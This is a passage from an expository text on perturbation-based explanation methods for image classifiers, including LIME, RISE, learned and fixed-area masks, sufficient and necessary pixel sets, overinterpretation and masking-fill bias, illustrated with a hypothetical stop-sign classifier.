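where C(M, k) is the number of ways to choose k parts from M. The weight is infinite when k is 0 or M, which forces the formula to match the classifier exactly on the fully covered and the uncovered image.

No linear formula can represent "either is enough." When all eight combinations count equally in the fit, the formula for classifier B predicts 0.27 when everything is covered, but the true score is 0.05. For the whole photograph it predicts 1.17, which is impossible for a probability. Errors this large suggest that the parts interact. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest measuring how well the formula fits the masked images and reporting the result to the user, and this check is worth doing when using LIME on a stop sign.

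"'Why Should I Trust You?': Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier" tested LIME's faithfulness mainly on text rather than images. The paper trained classifiers to label book and DVD reviews as positive or negative, and limited them to at most ten words per review so that the words each classifier used were known. LIME recovered more than 90% of those words on average. A rival procedure that removed one word at a time did much worse on decision trees, because changing one word often had no effect on the prediction. Masking one part of an image at a time has the same weakness. The test supports LIME's approach of removing several parts together, although a superpixel is a less natural unit than a word.

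To test whether LIME's explanations help people, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students, first without the explanations and then with them. Before seeing the explanations, 12 students mentioned snow as a possible cue and 10 trusted the classifier. Afterwards, 25 mentioned snow and 3 trusted it. Because the classifier was built to use the background, the experiment shows that LIME can expose a strong, simple shortcut, but not how well it works when two cues can replace each other.

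LIME was slow on images, taking about ten minutes to explain one prediction by Inception, a large network at the time. The choice of superpixels also matters, because LIME can't separate two cues inside the same superpixel. No selection of superpixels can isolate a property of the whole image, such as a sepia tint. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology*, a 2026 review of methods for medical images, warns that LIME's results vary between runs and depend on the kernel width, the segmentation and the sampling. It recommends repeating the procedure and checking whether the parts keep the same ranking.

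### RISE: averaging over random masks

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, dispensed with both the superpixels and the formula. RISE covers the image with thousands of random masks and gives each pixel the average score of the masked images in which it was visible. If s(x, M) is the score for image x under mask M, and M(p) is the mask's value at pixel p, the estimate from N masks is

r(p) = [s(x, M₁) × M₁(p) + … + s(x, M_N) × M_N(p)] ÷ (N × q),

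where q is the average value of the masks, usually 0.5. A mask that keeps the decisive parts visible produces a high score, which raises the value of every pixel that it leaves uncovered. Over many masks, the irrelevant pixels appear equally often in high-scoring and low-scoring images, so only the relevant ones stand out.

Masking every pixel independently would produce speckled images and an enormous number of possible masks. RISE therefore starts with a 7 by 7 grid and randomly covers or reveals each square. It enlarges the grid until it is slightly larger than the image, smoothing the edges so that mask values range from 0 to 1, and then crops it at a random position. A value of 0.3 dims a pixel to 30% of its brightness. On a 224-pixel image, the squares are as coarse as Grad-CAM's grid, so the lettering of a small sign is also hard to separate from its rim with RISE. A finer grid would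 help, but it needs more masks for an equally reliable average.

RISE can detect redundancy because, with half of the squares covered, about a quarter of the masks hide both of two redundant parts if each fits into its own square. If classifier B's three parts are treated as single squares, the letters and the rim each get 0.935 and the surroundings get 0.74. The 0.74 looks high only because RISE doesn't subtract a baseline. The average score over all eight combinations is 0.72, so a part with no influence would get 0.72. Only the differences between places on a RISE map are therefore informative.

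For the mirror classifier, the values are 0.515 for the letters and the rim and 0.32 for the surroundings, against an average of 0.30. These values differ from the average by the same amounts as classifier B's, so the two maps would look identical after the usual rescaling of colours. RISE has the same limitation as Shapley values because it also averages over the states of the other parts.

Petsiuk and colleagues tested whether RISE ranks pixels in the right order. In the deletion test, a program removes pixels starting with the most important ones according to the map, and plots the falling score. A good map produces a steep fall and a small area under the curve. The insertion test starts with a blurred image and restores the most important pixels first, so a larger area is better. On ImageNet photographs and a ResNet-50 network, the results were:

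| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Sliding patch | 0.142 | 0.662 |
| LIME | 0.122 | 0.694 |
| RISE | 0.108 | 0.727 |

RISE also came first on a second network, VGG16, but it ran the classifier far more times than the other methods did. On ResNet-50, it used 8,000 masks per photograph, while LIME used 1,000 and the sliding patch, 64 pixels wide with a stride of 8, had only 441 positions. RISE's maps were better at these settings, but the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the random masks and how much from the extra computation. Petsiuk and colleagues acknowledge that RISE is computationally heavy and that sampling sometimes leaves noise in its maps.

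### Learning the most informative mask

Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, took a different approach. Instead of averaging over many masks, they search for the smallest one that destroys the prediction. Their mask m gives each pixel a value from 1 (untouched) to 0 (fully replaced), usually by a blurred version of the image. In its basic form, the search minimises

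λ × (amount covered) + (score of the masked image).

The first term discourages covering too much, and the second encourages covering whatever lowers the score. The constant λ sets their relative weight. Suppose that the letters and the rim each occupy 10% of the photograph given to classifier B, and that the amount covered is expressed as a fraction of the image. With λ = 1, the sum is 0.97 if nothing is covered, 0.10 + 0.92 = 1.02 if only the letters are covered, and 0.20 + 0.15 = 0.35 if both parts are covered. The best mask therefore covers both, and a single picture shows the redundancy.

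The reverse search, which Fong and Vedaldi call the preservation game, looks for the smallest part of the image that keeps the score high. For classifier B with λ = 1, it keeps only the letters or only the rim. The results are reversed for the mirror classifier, where the deletion search covers only one of the two parts and the preservation search keeps both. Running both searches therefore distinguishes two classifiers that have the same Shapley values.

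The search needs extra restrictions because networks respond unpredictably to strange images. In one of Fong and Vedaldi's examples, an unrestricted mask was supposed to remove a pole but lowered the score by adding sharp, unnatural patterns to the sky. Their full objective is

λ₁ × Σ(1 − m(u)) + λ₂ × Σ|∇m(u)|^β + average score over small shifts.

The first sum measures how much the mask covers. The second penalises ragged masks, since ∇m(u) is the change in the mask between neighbouring pixels at position u. The third term shifts the image at random by up to three pixels, so that the mask's effect can't depend on exact alignment. The mask also starts as a coarse grid of 28 by 28 values, which the program enlarges and blurs. Fong and Vedaldi used λ₁ = 0.0001, λ₂ = 0.01 and β = 3.

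Each search took 300 steps, far fewer than LIME's 5,000 masked images. But each step requires the gradient of the score, so the method doesn't work on a classifier that outsiders can only query. The search also may not find the best mask, since it only makes small improvements to the current one.

In the main test, Fong and Vedaldi checked whether the masks were small. They drew the tightest box around the highlighted area of each map, blurred the photograph inside the box and measured how far the score fell. They compared the smallest boxes needed to remove 80%, 90%, 95% and 99% of the score. On average, their method needed smaller boxes than the other methods, including the sliding patch, at all four levels.

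The learned masks did less well at pointing to the object. In the pointing game, a map scores a hit if its highest point lies on an object of the chosen class. On about 20,000 photographs of everyday scenes, the learned masks scored a hit 37.5% of the time, the sliding patch 44.5%, and a rule that always picked the centre of the image 27.9%. Fong and Vedaldi had not expected to do well on this test, because the smallest decisive area needn't be on the object. For "chocolate sauce", one mask covered a spoon and not the jar of sauce. They covered each by hand and confirmed that hiding the spoon lowered the classifier's score more. The pointing game would count that mask as a miss, even though it covered what the classifier was using.

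Researchers can also use learned masks to test a hypothesis across many images. Fong and Vedaldi suspected that animals' faces mattered more than their feet, so they compared the masks at marked eyes and feet in 3,558 photographs of 76 kinds of animal. For all 76 kinds, the eyes mattered more on average. A researcher could use the same design to compare the letters and rims of several thousand stop signs. This would be much stronger evidence than one striking map.

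### Fixing the area in advance

A weakness of this method is that its result depends on the exchange rate λ. With λ = 5 in the example above, covering both parts of the sign gives a total of 1.00 + 0.15 = 1.15, more than the 0.97 for covering nothing, so the search would leave the photograph untouched even though the classifier hasn't changed. In *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019) objected that the terms of the older objective measure different kinds of thing, so it is unclear what a particular compromise between them means.

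Their solution is to fix the visible area a, such as 10% of the image, and find the smooth mask of that size that gives the highest score. To enforce the area, the program sorts the mask's values and penalises any departure from a list with the right numbers of zeros and ones. The penalty is so strong that its exact size hardly affects the result. Repeating the search for several areas yields a more meaningful number, which is in principle the smallest area at which a mask of the same smooth kind gives at least the original score.

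This makes photographs easier to compare. A developer could report that a classifier needs 5% of one image and 20% of another, without explaining a choice of λ. But for classifier B, a mask large enough for only one part would keep either the letters or the rim, and the picture would not show that the other works equally well.

Fong and colleagues also checked whether the score rises steadily as the visible area grows. For 98.45% of the ImageNet validation photographs, it did so until the score with the mask matched the original score. In the pointing game on the PASCAL VOC photographs, the method was right 88.0% of the time with VGG16, against 86.9% for RISE and 69.6% for always choosing the centre. The method's advantage over RISE is small, and it requires considerable computation. It takes 1,600 steps for each area, or 9,600 for the six areas that Fong and colleagues normally used.

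### How the methods compare in 2026

These methods are still standard baselines, but newer ones are faster and do better in some tests. Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, compared nine methods on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and four networks. They scored each map by its insertion area minus its deletion area. RISE averaged 0.422 and took 12.8 seconds per photograph. A smooth mask limited to 10% of the image, probably a version of the fixed-area method, averaged 0.386 and took 4.7 seconds. Their method, Ra-NEM, averaged 0.494 and took 0.004 seconds.

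Ra-NEM is so fast because it does the work during training, when a second network learns from 10,000 photographs to predict the map directly. This network has to be trained separately for each classifier it explains. Its training rewards good insertion and deletion curves, which were also the measures used in the comparison, so Ra-NEM was likely to have some advantage. The fixed-area mask was at a disadvantage because it selects a set of pixels without ranking them. Results also differed greatly between networks, which the averages don't show. RISE was the best method on VGG16, 0.139 ahead of Ra-NEM, but did poorly on two newer designs.

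In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) tested 13 methods on eight networks, again with 1,000 photographs. They counted how often the highest point of a map fell inside a box around the object, which a random point would do about 61% of the time. They also measured how much each map changed when the photograph changed slightly. The results for ResNet-50 and for ViT-B/16, a network of the newer transformer type, were:

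| Method | Hits, ResNet-50 | Hits, ViT-B/16 | Change in map, ResNet-50 | Change in map, ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding patch | 95% | 76% | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| LIME | 94% | 87% | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| RISE | 82% | 73% | 0.3 | 0.2 |

The sliding patch had more hits than RISE on seven of the eight networks, so covering several parts together doesn't necessarily help to locate an object. Of the three methods, RISE produced the most stable maps on every network and LIME the least stable. The rankings of methods by hits agreed only weakly between networks, with an average correlation of 0.35, where 1 would mean identical rankings. So a developer can't choose a method for a stop-sign classifier just because it did well on another network.

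Neither comparison tests whether a map distinguishes redundancy from joint need. A good map ranks the letters and the rim above the surroundings for both classifier B and the mirror classifier, so the same map could do well on both. *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (2026) identifies the underlying limitation, which is that random masks, learned masks and fitted formulas usually end up as a single score per region. A single score per region cannot show that the letters matter only when the rim is hidden.

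## Parts the classifier needs and parts that are enough

A researcher can list the combinations of parts that keep the label and the combinations whose loss changes it, instead of reducing the masked runs to one number per part. For classifier B, the list shows that the letters and the rim can replace each other, which Shapley values and RISE maps don't show. It also gives an exact meaning to the claim that a part is "needed" or "enough".

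The definitions come from the theory of actual causality, which concerns the causes of particular events. *Explaining Image Classifiers* (Chockler and Halpern, 2024) applied to classifiers one of the theory's definitions of an explanation, which has clauses about necessity and sufficiency. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (Kelly and Chockler, 2025) then defined one set of pixels for necessity, one for sufficiency, and one for the two combined.

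### Sufficient, necessary and complete sets

Each pixel works like a switch. It is on if it has its original value and off if it has the fill value. The output is also on or off, depending on whether the classifier still gives the photograph its original label. With these switches, the definitions are short:

- A sufficient set keeps the original label when its pixels are on and all the others are off.
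- A necessary set changes the label when its pixels are off and all the others are on.
- A complete set passes both tests.

Each set must also be minimal, meaning that no smaller set inside it passes the same tests. Without this condition, the whole photograph would always count as a sufficient set.

To apply the definitions to classifier B, we treat the letters (L), the rim (R) and the surroundings (S) as the switches. We assume the image keeps its label if the stop-sign score is at least 0.5. The scores come from the eight combinations in the previous section.

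| Set | Score with only this set visible | Score with only this set covered |
|---|---|---|
| L | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| R | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| S | 0.15 | 0.95 |
| L and R | 0.95 | 0.15 |
| L and S | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| R and S | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| All three | 0.97 | 0.05 |

The letters are a minimal sufficient set, and so is the rim. All the other sets that reach 0.5 in the middle column contain the letters or the rim, so none of them is minimal. In the right-hand column, the score falls below 0.5 only when both the letters and the rim are covered, so the two together are the only minimal necessary set. Because this set also passes the sufficiency test, it is the complete set.

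The mirror classifier recognises the sign only when both parts are visible, so these results are reversed. Its only minimal sufficient set is the letters and the rim together, and each alone is a minimal necessary set. Its complete set is the same as classifier B's, so publishing only the complete set hides the difference between the two classifiers, as the Shapley values did.

Fong and Vedaldi learn deletion masks to find something close to a necessary set of parts, and preservation masks to find something close to a sufficient set. The same runs can yield both kinds of set, because showing only the letters is the same experiment as covering the rim and the surroundings.

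### What "relies on the letters" can mean

The sentence "the classifier relies on the letters" has at least three readings. It can mean that the letters are enough, which is true of classifier B but not of the mirror classifier; that they are needed, which is true of the mirror classifier but not of classifier B; or that they belong to some minimal sufficient set, which is true of both. A developer who wants to know whether a sticker over the word would stop the classifier from recognizing the sign needs to know whether the letters are needed, because they can be enough without being needed.

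An occlusion map only tests whether patches are needed, since everything outside the patch stays visible. For classifier A, covering the letters lowered the score to 0.31, so the letters are necessary if the threshold is 0.5. No run showed the letters alone, so we don't know whether they are also enough. Kelly and Chockler instead count a label as surviving if it is still the top label. "Stop sign" may still be the top label at 0.31, in which case the letters would not be necessary by their criterion.

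Explaining an election involves a similar ambiguity. In an example from Chockler and Halpern, a candidate wins if at least one of three voters votes for them. If all three do, each vote is enough to explain the victory, although cancelling any one of them would not change the result. Chockler and Halpern use the example to argue against an earlier definition by Mothilal and colleagues, under which only the three votes together count as an explanation. They also describe a picture of a cat in which the ears and nose might be enough for the label, and so might the tail and hind paws, or the front paws and fur. Most explanation tools report only one such set, so if a tool reports that the letters of a stop sign are enough, the rim might be enough too.

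Such cases also occur with real networks. *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) includes a photograph of a starfish with four separate sufficient sets. In another photograph, a person stands in front of a bus. The bus's rear tyre is enough for the label "bus", but the front tyre is enough only with a small piece of the rear one.

Redundant sets also distort the deletion test, which counts a faster fall in the score as better. The starfish's score stays high for a long time because all four sets have to be removed. The area under its curve, adjusted for the original score, is 0.32, compared with 0.1 for a bison with a single decisive region. Chockler and colleagues conclude that a low deletion value is a poor measure of an explanation's quality. Classifier B supports their argument, because even if a map correctly ranked the letters and the rim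 first, the score would still be 0.92 after the letters were removed.

### When showing more changes the label

A few pixels can be enough for a label, yet adding more of the same photograph can change that label. Kelly and Chockler call a classifier monotonic if this never happens, and they show that image classifiers are not monotonic. In their example, a ResNet-50 network labels a whole photograph "ladybug" with a score of 0.46. A small set of the photograph's pixels is enough for that label, but adding a few more of the original pixels changes it to "adolescent newt". The paper gives the number of added pixels as 10 in one place and 20 in another, out of roughly 50,000 in a 224-by-224-pixel image.

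A sufficient set is therefore only guaranteed to keep the label when everything else is covered. Even if the letters of a stop sign are enough by themselves, the label could change when half of the rim is also visible. Kelly and Chockler also define a stricter set, which must keep the label whatever else is visible. Classifier B's letters meet this definition, since the four combinations that include them score between 0.90 and 0.97. With thousands of separate pixels, there are too many combinations to test them all.

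Non-monotonicity also means that a sufficient set and a necessary set may have no pixels in common. In a monotonic classifier they must overlap, because otherwise covering the necessary set would leave the sufficient set fully visible, and the label would have to both change and stay the same. In the ladybug photograph, the two sets can be entirely separate. When only the sufficient set and the few extra pixels are visible, the label is "newt". Covering all the remaining pixels thus changes the label, so those pixels contain a necessary set, and none of them belongs to the sufficient set. Someone who looked only at the necessary set could miss the pixels that are enough by themselves.

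### Why exact answers are out of reach

With three hand-drawn parts, eight runs are enough to find every sufficient, necessary and complete set exactly. With single pixels, even checking a proposed set is hard. Suppose 100 pixels keep the label "stop sign" and a researcher wants to confirm that the set is minimal. If the classifier were monotonic, this would take 100 runs, each covering a different one of those pixels. If every run lost the label, no smaller subset could keep it. If the classifier isn't monotonic, some subset of 60 pixels might keep the label even though every subset of 99 loses it, so the researcher would have to try all of the roughly 1.3 × 10³⁰ smaller subsets.

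A cleverer method might avoid trying them all, but probably no fast method always works. Chockler and colleagues proved that deciding whether a set is a minimal sufficient set is co-NP-complete, and Kelly and Chockler extended the result to necessary and complete sets. "Co-NP" means that a wrong "yes" can be disproved with a short piece of evidence, in this case a smaller subset that keeps the label, which can be checked in one run. "Complete" means that a fast method for this problem would give a fast method for every problem in co-NP, and most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists.

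The proof starts from a known co-NP-complete problem, deciding whether a logical formula is false for every combination of its on/off variables. It uses an artificial classifier with one pixel for each variable, which keeps its label when exactly one of two things is true: the formula holds, or all the pixels are visible. If the formula is never true, only the complete image keeps the label, so the full set of pixels is a minimal sufficient set. If the formula is true for some combination, the full set is not a minimal sufficient set, because either a smaller set keeps the label or the formula holds for the complete image and the label is lost there. A fast test for minimal sufficient sets would therefore also solve the formula problem quickly.

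This worst-case result is a good reason to settle for an approximation, though it doesn't prove that any particular stop-sign classifier is hard to analyse. Methods based on formal logic offer exact guarantees, but according to Kelly and Chockler they are efficient only for monotonic or linear models.

### How ReX finds approximate sets

ReX, the tool that Chockler and colleagues built, ranks the pixels and then uncovers them in order until the label returns. It needs only the classifier's outputs, and works as follows:

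1. Divide the photograph at random into four rectangles.
2. Run the classifier on the 14 combinations in which some rectangles are visible and others are covered.
3. Give each rectangle a number called its responsibility for the label.
4. Divide the rectangles that matter into four again and repeat. If two rectangles are needed together, keep one visible while dividing the other. Stop when a rectangle contains fewer than 10 pixels or when all four have the same responsibility.
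5. Start again from another random division, 20 times in all, and average the responsibility of each pixel.
6. Cover the whole photograph and uncover the pixels from the highest responsibility to the lowest, until the original label returns.

The random restarts matter when the stop sign is exactly in the middle of the picture. If the first division cut the sign into quarters, all four rectangles might be equally important, and comparing them would not show which part of the sign the classifier uses. A different division might put most of the word "STOP" into one rectangle.

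Chockler and colleagues define a pixel's responsibility as 1 divided by the size of the smallest minimal sufficient set that contains it, or 0 if there is no such set. The same definition works for parts instead of pixels. In classifier B, the letters and the rim each have a responsibility of 1, and the surroundings have 0. In the mirror classifier, the letters and the rim each have ½. Responsibility therefore differs between the two classifiers, while Shapley values are the same for both.

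ReX's published algorithm instead uses the formula 1 ÷ (k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other parts that must already be covered before covering this one changes the label. That gives ½ for classifier B's letters and 1 for the mirror classifier's, the opposite order from the other formula. Both formulas rank the parts within each classifier identically, and the last step of ReX uses only the ranking. But comparing responsibility values between classifiers without knowing which formula produced them would be a mistake.

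The set of pixels that ReX returns is always sufficient, because the last run confirms it, but it may include pixels that could be left out. The ranking also assumes that the most important pixels lie inside the most important rectangles. This assumption keeps the number of runs proportional to the number of pixels. Chockler and colleagues accept that it can fail in principle, particularly for images manipulated to fool a network, but say that they don't encounter this in practice. ReX took about six seconds per photograph on a ResNet-50 network, which is fast enough for a developer but too slow for use in a moving car. They list near-real-time methods for autonomous vehicles as future work.

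To find a complete set, Kelly and Chockler go down the same ranking and test two images at each step. One shows only the pixels taken so far, and the other shows everything else. The search stops when the first image has the original label and the second doesn't. With the complete set removed, the network labels the ladybug photograph "leaf beetle" and a photograph of a colobus monkey "guenon monkey". The second result suggested to Kelly and Chockler that the network uses the muzzle to tell the two kinds of monkey apart. For a stop sign, the label of the second image would show which other sign the classifier is closest to choosing.

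Like occlusion maps, these sets are of little use when the classifier misses a stop sign. Any part of the street could have contained a sign, so there is no obvious way to rank the pixels. Chockler and Halpern discuss the same problem for brain scans labelled "no tumour". They suggest that a sufficient set could be a net of pixels that can't belong to a tumour, with gaps smaller than the smallest possible tumour. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues, 2026) changes the scan instead of masking it. The program finds a similar scan labelled "tumour", takes the pixel values from its sufficient or complete set, and moves a small rectangle of the original scan towards those values until the label changes. The same experiment on a street photograph could show how small a change would have made the classifier report the sign.

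### How much of a photograph is enough

Kelly and Chockler measured the sets for three networks (ResNet-50, MobileNet and Swin-T) on three collections of photographs, including about 4,000 from ImageNet. They set every covered pixel to 0. On average, ReX needed 2,173 pixels, or about 4% of the image, to restore the original label. That is roughly an eighth of the face of a stop sign 150 pixels wide.

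The last step of ReX can also use rankings from other tools. With LIME's ranking, it needed about 14% of the image. With Grad-CAM's, it needed about 5% on ResNet-50 but 61% on Swin-T. The sets a developer finds therefore depend partly on the ranking, and the smallest one found gives only an upper limit on the number of pixels needed.

The size of a sufficient set also varies between networks. In experiments by Chockler and colleagues, ReX's sufficient sets for ImageNet photographs averaged 3.3% of the image for ResNet-50 and 2.9% for ConvNeXt, but 16.9% for a vision transformer. The transformer may use more of the scene, or it may just respond differently to a mostly blank image, and we can't tell which from the size of the sets.

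A set of pixels can also be sufficient for a label even when the label's score is very low. In one of Kelly and Chockler's examples, ResNet-50 labelled a photograph "washbasin" with a score of 0.6, and a small set of the photograph's pixels was sufficient for the same label with a score of only 0.04. A score of 0.04 can still be the highest because the probability is divided among 1,000 labels. A vehicle should not stop for a sign on a score that low, so for driving, the definition of sufficient pixels needs a minimum score.

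Kelly and Chockler handle this by requiring the set to reach at least δ times the original score, where δ is a chosen number. For classifier B and a single photograph, the parts that are enough depend on this choice. If the required score is 0.5, the letters are enough. If it is 0.91, the letters need either the rim or the surroundings with them. If it is 0.94, only the letters and the rim together are enough.

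The strictest version requires a complete set, which has the same score as the whole photograph. On average, such a set took up about 53% of the image with ReX's ranking, 54% with LIME's and 59% with Grad-CAM's. The amount varied widely between photographs, with a standard deviation of about 28 percentage points for ReX. By contrast, very little of the image is often enough to get the same top label.

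Some of those additional pixels lower the score. A complete set for the washbasin scored 0.757, more than the whole photograph, and removing the set changed the label to "toilet seat". To bring the score back down to 0.6, Kelly and Chockler had to add pixels until 82% of the image was visible. The network also labelled the added pixels "washbasin" when given them alone, even though they had lowered the score.

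### Fragments that people cannot read

A sufficient set doesn't have to be recognizable to people. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) found that the networks of the time classified scattered pixels with high confidence even when people could see no object in them, which they called overinterpretation.

Carter and colleagues ran their main experiments on CIFAR-10, a collection of pictures 32 pixels wide with ten labels, such as "airplane" and "bird". To find a sufficient set, their program covered one pixel at a time with the average value over all images, always choosing the pixel whose loss lowered the score least. It then uncovered pixels in reverse order until the picture reached a chosen score. This takes about 500,000 runs of the classifier for a picture with 1,024 pixels, and more than a billion for a photograph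 224 pixels wide and high. For ImageNet, they therefore used gradients to rank the pixels and covered many at once, which is much faster but can produce larger sets.

On CIFAR-10, the sets of pixels that reached a score of 0.99 averaged less than 5% of the picture, or about 50 pixels. When the program kept exactly 5% of every test picture, the networks were almost as accurate as on whole pictures. One network, a ResNet-18, was 94.8% accurate on the fragments and 95.2% accurate on the whole pictures. On a random 5% of the pixels, it was no better than guessing.

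Four people tried to label fragments of 100 pictures. With 5% of the pixels visible, they were right 19.2% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing and roughly 94% for people looking at whole CIFAR-10 pictures. Carter and colleagues think colour explains why the participants did better than chance, since blue pixels suggest an airplane, a ship or a bird. The sample is small, but the gap between accuracy on fragments and on whole pictures is too large for that to matter much.

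For ImageNet, Carter and colleagues used the Inception v3 network. On average, 9.14% of a photograph's pixels were enough for a score of 0.9, and many of these pixels lay outside the object. The set for a pizza was mostly the edge of the plate and the table, and the set for a giant panda included bamboo. In their examples of a traffic light and a street sign, the sufficient pixels were in the sky. Carter and colleagues warn that developers of self-driving cars should check carefully for this problem if their systems depend on such networks.

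The sky result comes from example photographs, not from a count over the traffic-light and street-sign classes. The position of a sufficient set also depends on the search method. On CIFAR-10, Carter and colleagues found sufficient sets concentrated at the edges of the pictures with the faster, gradient-based search, and different sufficient sets with the slower one. A set in the sky therefore shows that the sky pixels were enough for "street sign", but not whether the sign's own pixels would also have been enough.

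### From a meaningless fragment to an unsound classifier

It is natural to conclude from such fragments that the classifier is unsound, meaning that it gets the right answers for reasons that will fail elsewhere. Written out for a stop sign, the argument has four premises:

1. A fragment of the photograph is enough for a high "stop sign" score when everything else is covered.
2. If the fragment is enough by itself, the classifier depends on it when it labels the whole photograph.
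3. The fragment has nothing to do with what makes the object a stop sign.
4. A classifier that depends on something unrelated to stop signs will make mistakes when that thing is absent, or when it appears without a sign.

The opening premise is hard to dispute because the fragment's score is measured directly. The weakest step is the inference from the fragment to the whole photograph. The rim alone is enough for Classifier B, yet covering it lowers the score by only 0.05. In a classifier that isn't monotonic, the fragment's effect may even disappear when more of the photograph is visible.

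A more general objection to the same step is that the fragment is an off-distribution image. The networks were trained on whole photographs, never on a few dozen pixels against a flat background. Their scores still have to add up to one, so some label has to score highest, and nothing in training determined which. The search makes this worse because it tries a huge number of masked images and keeps those with high scores, which makes it well suited to finding images on which the network responds strangely.

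To address the suspicion that the high scores were just overconfidence, Carter and colleagues trained new networks on only the fragments, so that the networks would be familiar with them. On fragments of test pictures, the new ResNet-18 networks averaged 95.0% accuracy, about the same as networks trained and tested on whole pictures. Networks trained and tested on random fragments of the same size reached only about 51%. On ImageNet, with 10% of the pixels visible, Inception v3 reached 71.4%, compared with about 77% for the original network on whole photographs. Carter and colleagues conclude that the fragments contain real statistical patterns that distinguish the classes.

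This is good evidence that the fragments carry information about the label, but some of that information may come from how the program chose the pixels. For every picture, including the test pictures, it chose pixels that supported the original network's predicted label, which was usually correct. The arrangement of the visible pixels could therefore reveal the label even if their colours did not. The random fragments don't rule this out, because their arrangement had nothing to do with the label.

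The retraining also doesn't show that the original network uses these patterns on whole pictures. Another copy of the same ResNet-18, trained on whole pictures, was only 25.8% accurate when Carter and colleagues gave it the first copy's fragments. They take this as a sign that each copy relies on different patterns, which would agree with D'Amour and colleagues' findings on copies of one network. The low accuracy would also fit the objection that the fragments mostly exploit one copy's peculiar responses to strange images.

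The fragment may also be relevant to the sign even though people can't recognise it. Fifty scattered red and white pixels might mean nothing to a person but still record the sign's colours and roughly where its edge is. A fragment that lies entirely in the sky is much more likely to be irrelevant than one that people can't recognise.

The experiments give some support to the last premise, that such a classifier will make mistakes. The sufficient sets were smaller for pictures the networks misclassified than for pictures they classified correctly. The networks were less confident on the misclassified pictures, which would normally make the sets larger, so confidence doesn't explain the difference. Carter and colleagues also trained networks on pictures with a random 20% of the pixels set to zero. This made the sufficient sets larger and lowered accuracy on clean pictures by 1.0 to 2.6 percentage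 points, but it raised accuracy on blurred, noisy and otherwise damaged pictures by 5 to 6 points. They suggest that losing random pixels disrupts the misleading patterns. Training with missing pixels might also help with noise directly, in which case the gain is little evidence about overinterpretation.

If a patch of sky alone is enough for the classifier to output "stop sign", a developer can cover that patch in the otherwise intact photograph to see whether the classifier needs it there. If the label doesn't change, the sky may still be a redundant cue. The developer can then test the classifier on ordinary photographs of stop signs against sky, trees and buildings, and of similar junctions with open sky and no sign. If it misses signs without sky behind them, or reports signs where there is only sky, the evidence that it is unsound no longer comes only from masked images.

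## What fills the covered area, and whether the map can be trusted

An image classifier needs a value for every pixel. A researcher studying a text classifier can delete a word and close the gap, but convolutional networks such as ResNet-50 slide small filters across an unbroken grid of pixels and can't skip a hole in it. Covering the letters of a stop sign therefore always means replacing them with something, and the new score depends on the replacement as well as on the loss of the letters. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, see no clear justification for treating any of the common fills as neutral.

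### What each fill does to a stop sign

A black rectangle over the word STOP removes the letters, but it also adds four straight edges and a large dark shape that no unmasked sign has. Many researchers use grey instead, often the average colour of the training photographs. Grey is usually less disruptive than black, but on a red sign it still leaves a pale bar, which made the masked sign resemble "no entry" earlier. Random noise, with a different colour for each pixel, avoids the solid bar but adds a speckled texture.

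Blurring adds no hard edges, but it leaves some of the content in place. Jain and colleagues blurred whole ImageNet photographs, averaging each pixel with neighbours up to 10 pixels away, and could still roughly tell what the photographs showed. A blurred stop sign is a soft red blob on a pole, so a classifier that responds to redness might score it almost as highly as the sharp sign. Petsiuk and colleagues note that a good classifier can often use the surroundings to make up for a small blurred region. A small drop in score under blur is therefore weak evidence that the covered part doesn't matter.

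The researcher can also fill the rectangle with the sign's own red. This removes the white letters but keeps the colour, which separates two cues in the same region. If the score falls as far as it did with grey, the red between the letters contributed little to the drop. A blank red octagon probably wasn't in the training data either, but it looks less jarring than a sign with a black bar.

The shape of a mask can reveal the object underneath. A grey mask that follows the edge of the sign leaves a grey octagon on a pole. If the score stays high, the researcher might conclude that the classifier recognises the sign by its surroundings, when it is responding to the outline of the mask. A square mask avoids this but covers some of the background. The same problem arises when a researcher uncovers parts of an image on a plain canvas. Petsiuk and colleagues warn that an oval piece may be classified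 as a balloon, and an octagonal piece would have a crisp octagonal edge even if the original sign was blurred.

An image generator that fills the covered area with realistic scenery may restore what the mask removed. *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Balasubramanian and Feizi, 2023) gives the example of a dog's snout, which a generator may redraw because a snout is the most likely thing to be there. Given a red octagonal rim on a pole, a good generator would probably write STOP in the middle. The classifier's score would then hardly change, and the map would show the letters as unimportant even if the classifier relies on them.

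A generator can also introduce its own distortions, and Schneider and Vlachos (2022) warn in *Explaining Classifiers by Constructing Familiar Concepts* that people may blame the classifier for them. Their method redraws an image from a classifier's internal values and compares the result with a reference image from a second network trained only to reproduce pictures. Distortions that appear in both images can't be attributed to the classifier. A researcher who fills masks with generated scenery can check for this similarly by having the generator redraw a patch of road that shouldn't matter. If the classifier's score falls there too, the generator's drawing is affecting it.

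### Why a drop in the score may not measure reliance

These examples lead to a general objection to masking, which goes step by step:

1. Training makes a classifier's scores reliable only on images like those it was trained on.
2. A photograph with a patch over it is an off-distribution image, so its score may partly be a reaction to the patch.
3. The drop in the score therefore combines two effects, the loss of the covered content and the reaction to the patch.
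4. A single masked image shows only the combined effect, so a large drop doesn't prove that the classifier relied on the covered content.

The objection's first step is plausible for a classifier trained on whole photographs, but some training recipes include pictures with grey patches, which makes such patches familiar to the classifier. The last step is correct as it stands, though further masked images can help separate the two effects. The objection is mainly about how strongly the classifier reacts to the patch, which researchers can measure.

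### Evidence from convolutional networks and transformers

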